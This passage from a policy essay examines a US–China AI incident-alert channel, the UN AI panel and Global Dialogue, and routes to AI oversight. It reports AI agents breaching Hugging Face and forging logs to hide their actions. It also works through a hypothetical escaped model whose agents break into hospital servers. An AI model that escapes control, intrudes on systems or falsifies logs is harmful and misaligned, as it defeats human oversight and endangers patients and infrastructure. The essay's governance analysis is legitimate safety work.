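Better training methods also reduce the time available. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the operations needed to train a given model. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years. A secret project with 10,000 chips could wait two years for those methods and then finish training in under 11 months. With the same number of chips, the project would take less than three years in total instead of the eight shown in the table.

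If new chips were tracked from the factory, inspectors would need to search only for chips sold before tracking began. Each year of delay would therefore leave them with more chips to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to remain practical for some years, because so few companies can make advanced chips.

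## The US–China incident channel and the UN panel

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading countries in frontier AI, agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government will learn only what the other chooses to tell it, because the agreement doesn't let either country count the other's chips, test its models or enter its data centres.

### Two versions of one agreement

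The idea grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry then announced an AI dialogue, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Elmgren and Koh wrote before the September deal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, but the talks took until September.

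According to Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that developers in both countries police themselves and share information. The officials feared a Chinese model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, and accused Chinese companies of training models on the output of American ones. Chinese officials doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough.

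Both governments published short statements after President Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the English wording of each.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
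| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The term does not appear in the Chinese list of eight points of consensus, which puts AI seventh (Xinhua, 2026, *中美达成八点成果共识*). The difference probably doesn't change what the channel covers, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But it is a bad sign, because the channel will depend on shared definitions.

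### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

The result Bessent announced afterwards was about weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then says that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version is narrower, since a drone that picks its own target would break the first but might not break the second. Either would go further than the 2024 agreement between Xi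 and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and "minimum guardrails" may refer only to the military commitment, so the claim needs better evidence.

In AsiaOne's report of his remarks, Bessent did not mention the incident channel or any exchange of testing methods. The channel may still exist, since two governments can exchange contact details without announcing it. Relations were friendly but strained. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding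 and a brief hug, with the disputes over AI chips unresolved.

### What an alert channel needs

A working channel needs a threshold for sending an alert, a contact who will answer, a deadline, a minimum list of what the alert must contain, and a rule on how the receiver may use that information. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a useful comparison. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had acknowledged the disaster only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, two days after the accident.

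| Element | US–China channel, September statements | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An "incident", undefined | A release of radioactive material that has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect another country's safety |
| Contact | None named | Each country names one, available at all times |
| Deadline | None | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
| Contents | None listed | Time, place, cause, size of the release, weather, measurements, protective steps |
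| Use by the receiver | No rule | Unrestricted, unless the sender marks the information confidential |

The threshold for reporting an incident is the hardest part to define. In the September talks, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Elmgren and Koh would cover sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. *Incident reporting*, an undated policy proposal, sets the threshold at death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour.

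OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July is a good test of these definitions. Chen reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they did by forging logs. Nobody was hurt, so Elmgren and Koh's definition probably excludes it. The clean-up might have cost more than $200,000, and American officials could have argued either way about national security. Yet a Chinese official would surely have wanted to know about the breach. A threshold based on harm also excludes an escape that staff catch before it does harm, which may be the most useful kind to learn from. The regular dialogue would suit those cases better, because they don't need an immediate response.

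An incident channel needs a contact on each side who answers calls. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Elmgren and Koh therefore want civilian bodies to host the channel and hold regular exchanges in quiet times. The State Department and CAISI, the American testing centre, could host one end, and China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, could host the other. CAISI would bring technical knowledge, but with a $10 million budget it would struggle to staff a desk day and night.

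In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on an existing maritime forum between the two militaries. They argue that such forums can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

*Incident reporting* proposes a **deadline** of 48 hours from the incident itself. An agent can go unnoticed for longer than that, so a government could miss the deadline before it knew anything had happened. Counting from when a government learns of the incident would be fairer, though companies may have days or weeks to tell their own governments, depending on the law. A short first warning within a few hours, with details to follow, would be better than a complete report on the second day.

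An incident message should give the receiver enough information to defend itself even if it distrusts the sender. For a cyber incident, this means the addresses the AI agents are using, the flaw they exploit and a way to recognise the agents. Elmgren and Koh would keep blame out of the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. This is sensible, but nobody may know in the first hours whether an attack was deliberate, so the sender should share the facts before that question is settled.

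A sender's willingness to report depends on how the receiver may use the information. A government will be slow to report an accident if the other side can publish the message or cite it as grounds for sanctions. Under a strict secrecy rule, however, the receiver could not warn a third country under attack. The 1986 convention's compromise, in which the sender marks what is confidential, would suit AI too.

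### An escaped model, hour by hour

Suppose Larkmoor is an American company and its unreleased model, Heron, escapes from a test. Copies of an agent built on Heron break into hospital servers in the United States and China. They control ten servers at first, and the number doubles every six hours.

| Hours since the escape | What happens | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents leave the test environment | 10 |
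| 12 | Larkmoor notices | 40 |
| 24 | Larkmoor tells the US government | 160 |
| 36 | Engineers in China trace the attack to American addresses | 640 |
| 48 | Washington sends an alert | 2,560 |
| 54 | Beijing gives hospitals the means to block the agents | 5,120 |

If Washington had sent the alert as soon as it heard from Larkmoor, and Beijing had again taken six hours, the hospitals could have started blocking the agents at hour 30, with 320 servers affected. Washington's 24-hour delay multiplied the number of affected servers by 16.

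The US government would have reasons to wait. Larkmoor's first account might be wrong, and a false alarm would be embarrassing. The alert would reveal that an American company had built a model this good at hacking. It would also describe a flaw that American hospitals had not yet fixed, which Chinese hackers could use to attack them. Lawyers might point out that the message could end up as evidence in a lawsuit against Larkmoor.

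Beijing could have asked for an explanation at hour 36, but it would also have reasons to stay silent. Asking would show the Americans which networks had been hit and how quickly Chinese engineers had noticed. Officials might suspect an intelligence operation and prefer to watch the intruders or prepare a response. When the alert arrived, they would have to consider that a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. The technical details help because Chinese engineers can check them within minutes, whether or not they believe the explanation.

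If the escaped model were Chinese, Beijing would have another reason to say nothing. Bessent already cites "dangerous" Chinese models as a reason for the United States to keep its lead, so an admission could strengthen the case for tighter chip controls. An American promise not to use alerts to justify such controls would help a little, but a president cannot stop Congress from acting on what it learns.

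Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel, which is the easiest kind to agree on but would permit every delay in this example. A binding duty might not work much better. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no country declared an accident. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia, a party to the 1986 convention, denied responsibility.

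Instruments in neighbouring countries could detect the ruthenium, but they can't detect a stolen model or an agent that has not yet done any damage, so a government that keeps quiet about either is less likely to be caught. Under the nuclear convention, warnings also go to the IAEA, which passes them on to other countries. The US–China channel connects only those two governments, and neither would have had to tell Kenya if Heron's agents had reached a hospital in Nairobi.

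The channel is still worth having because it takes very few resources to run, and in many accidents both governments will want the same thing. In the example, a single early message would have spared 4,800 servers. But it would be a mistake to treat a lack of messages as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has taken a different approach that includes every country but provides no inspectors. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and are to summarize it in an annual report. The report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel's mandate excludes military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments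 and others discuss AI governance and the panel presents its report.

The panel is more like the UN's climate panel than the IAEA. It can't demand a model, a company's incident log or an interview with an engineer. The panel can't assess Heron if Larkmoor has published nothing about it. It is also designed to report only once a year, and at the current pace the time horizon of frontier models would grow about tenfold between reports.

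The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists its four themes: safe and trustworthy AI, AI's opportunities and implications, divides in AI between countries, and human rights. The recording of the safety session, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, runs just under three hours. That is time for fewer than 60 three-minute statements, and the UN has 193 members. Such a meeting can show which worries are widely shared, but it can't settle the wording of an incident threshold. In January, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Dialogue work towards a global roadmap with priorities in a planned sequence, which would give later meetings more definite work.

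The United States and China disagree about how much the UN should do. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Two days after the two governments announced their agreement, China's foreign ministry said that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and that talks with Washington could continue alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

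China supports the UN, but that doesn't quite mean it supports strict rules. At a G20 meeting in early September, it signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement that discourages AI-specific regulation, according to Chen.

The panel could still help the United States and China define an AI incident, which they have not yet managed to do. A neutral account of which AI failures have spread across borders, how fast and with what warning signs would be a good basis for a definition. Each government might accept a definition from the panel's 40 scientists more easily than one from the other's negotiators.

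### OpenAI's proposal and the choice of route

In May 2026 OpenAI backed another kind of institution, an international AI body led by the United States that would include China. OpenAI's support matters somewhat because it would be among the first companies such a body checked. But supporting a body that may never exist commits a company to little, and both governments have since taken positions that make one unlikely. Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and China, which wants the UN in charge, is unlikely to accept American leadership.

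The proposal does address a weakness of the other two routes, which is that neither gives anyone access to a developer.

| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral: the US–China channel | About four months from the Beijing summit to an agreement; an alert could take minutes | Low outside the two countries, which answer to nobody else | Whatever each government volunteers |
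| Universal: the UN panel and Dialogue | A little over ten months from their creation to the first meeting; one report a year | High, although the United States objects to the panel | Existing research |
| A few states: OpenAI's proposed body | Unknown; permanent staff could work quickly once it existed | Depends on whether China and the excluded countries accept it | Potentially the deepest, if members passed laws letting its staff in |

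The bilateral route is the best of the three for warnings. It needs one office in each country and a short form, and each additional member would make senders more cautious about sharing secrets. It is a poor basis for rules that other countries must follow, because they would have no part in making them. The UN can represent those countries, but 193 governments would probably take years to agree on who may enter a data centre.

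A small group of governments is the most plausible route to inspections, because a few governments control most of the companies and chips that matter. The group would have to include both the United States and China. The international testing network, which China has not joined, has no access to China's closed models. If China joined, the United States would have to let inspectors who answered partly to Beijing into American laboratories, and China would have to do the same for American inspectors. The two governments have so far agreed only to talk, and they haven't published the rules for those talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and naming a contact on each side would be a modest enough task for that meeting.
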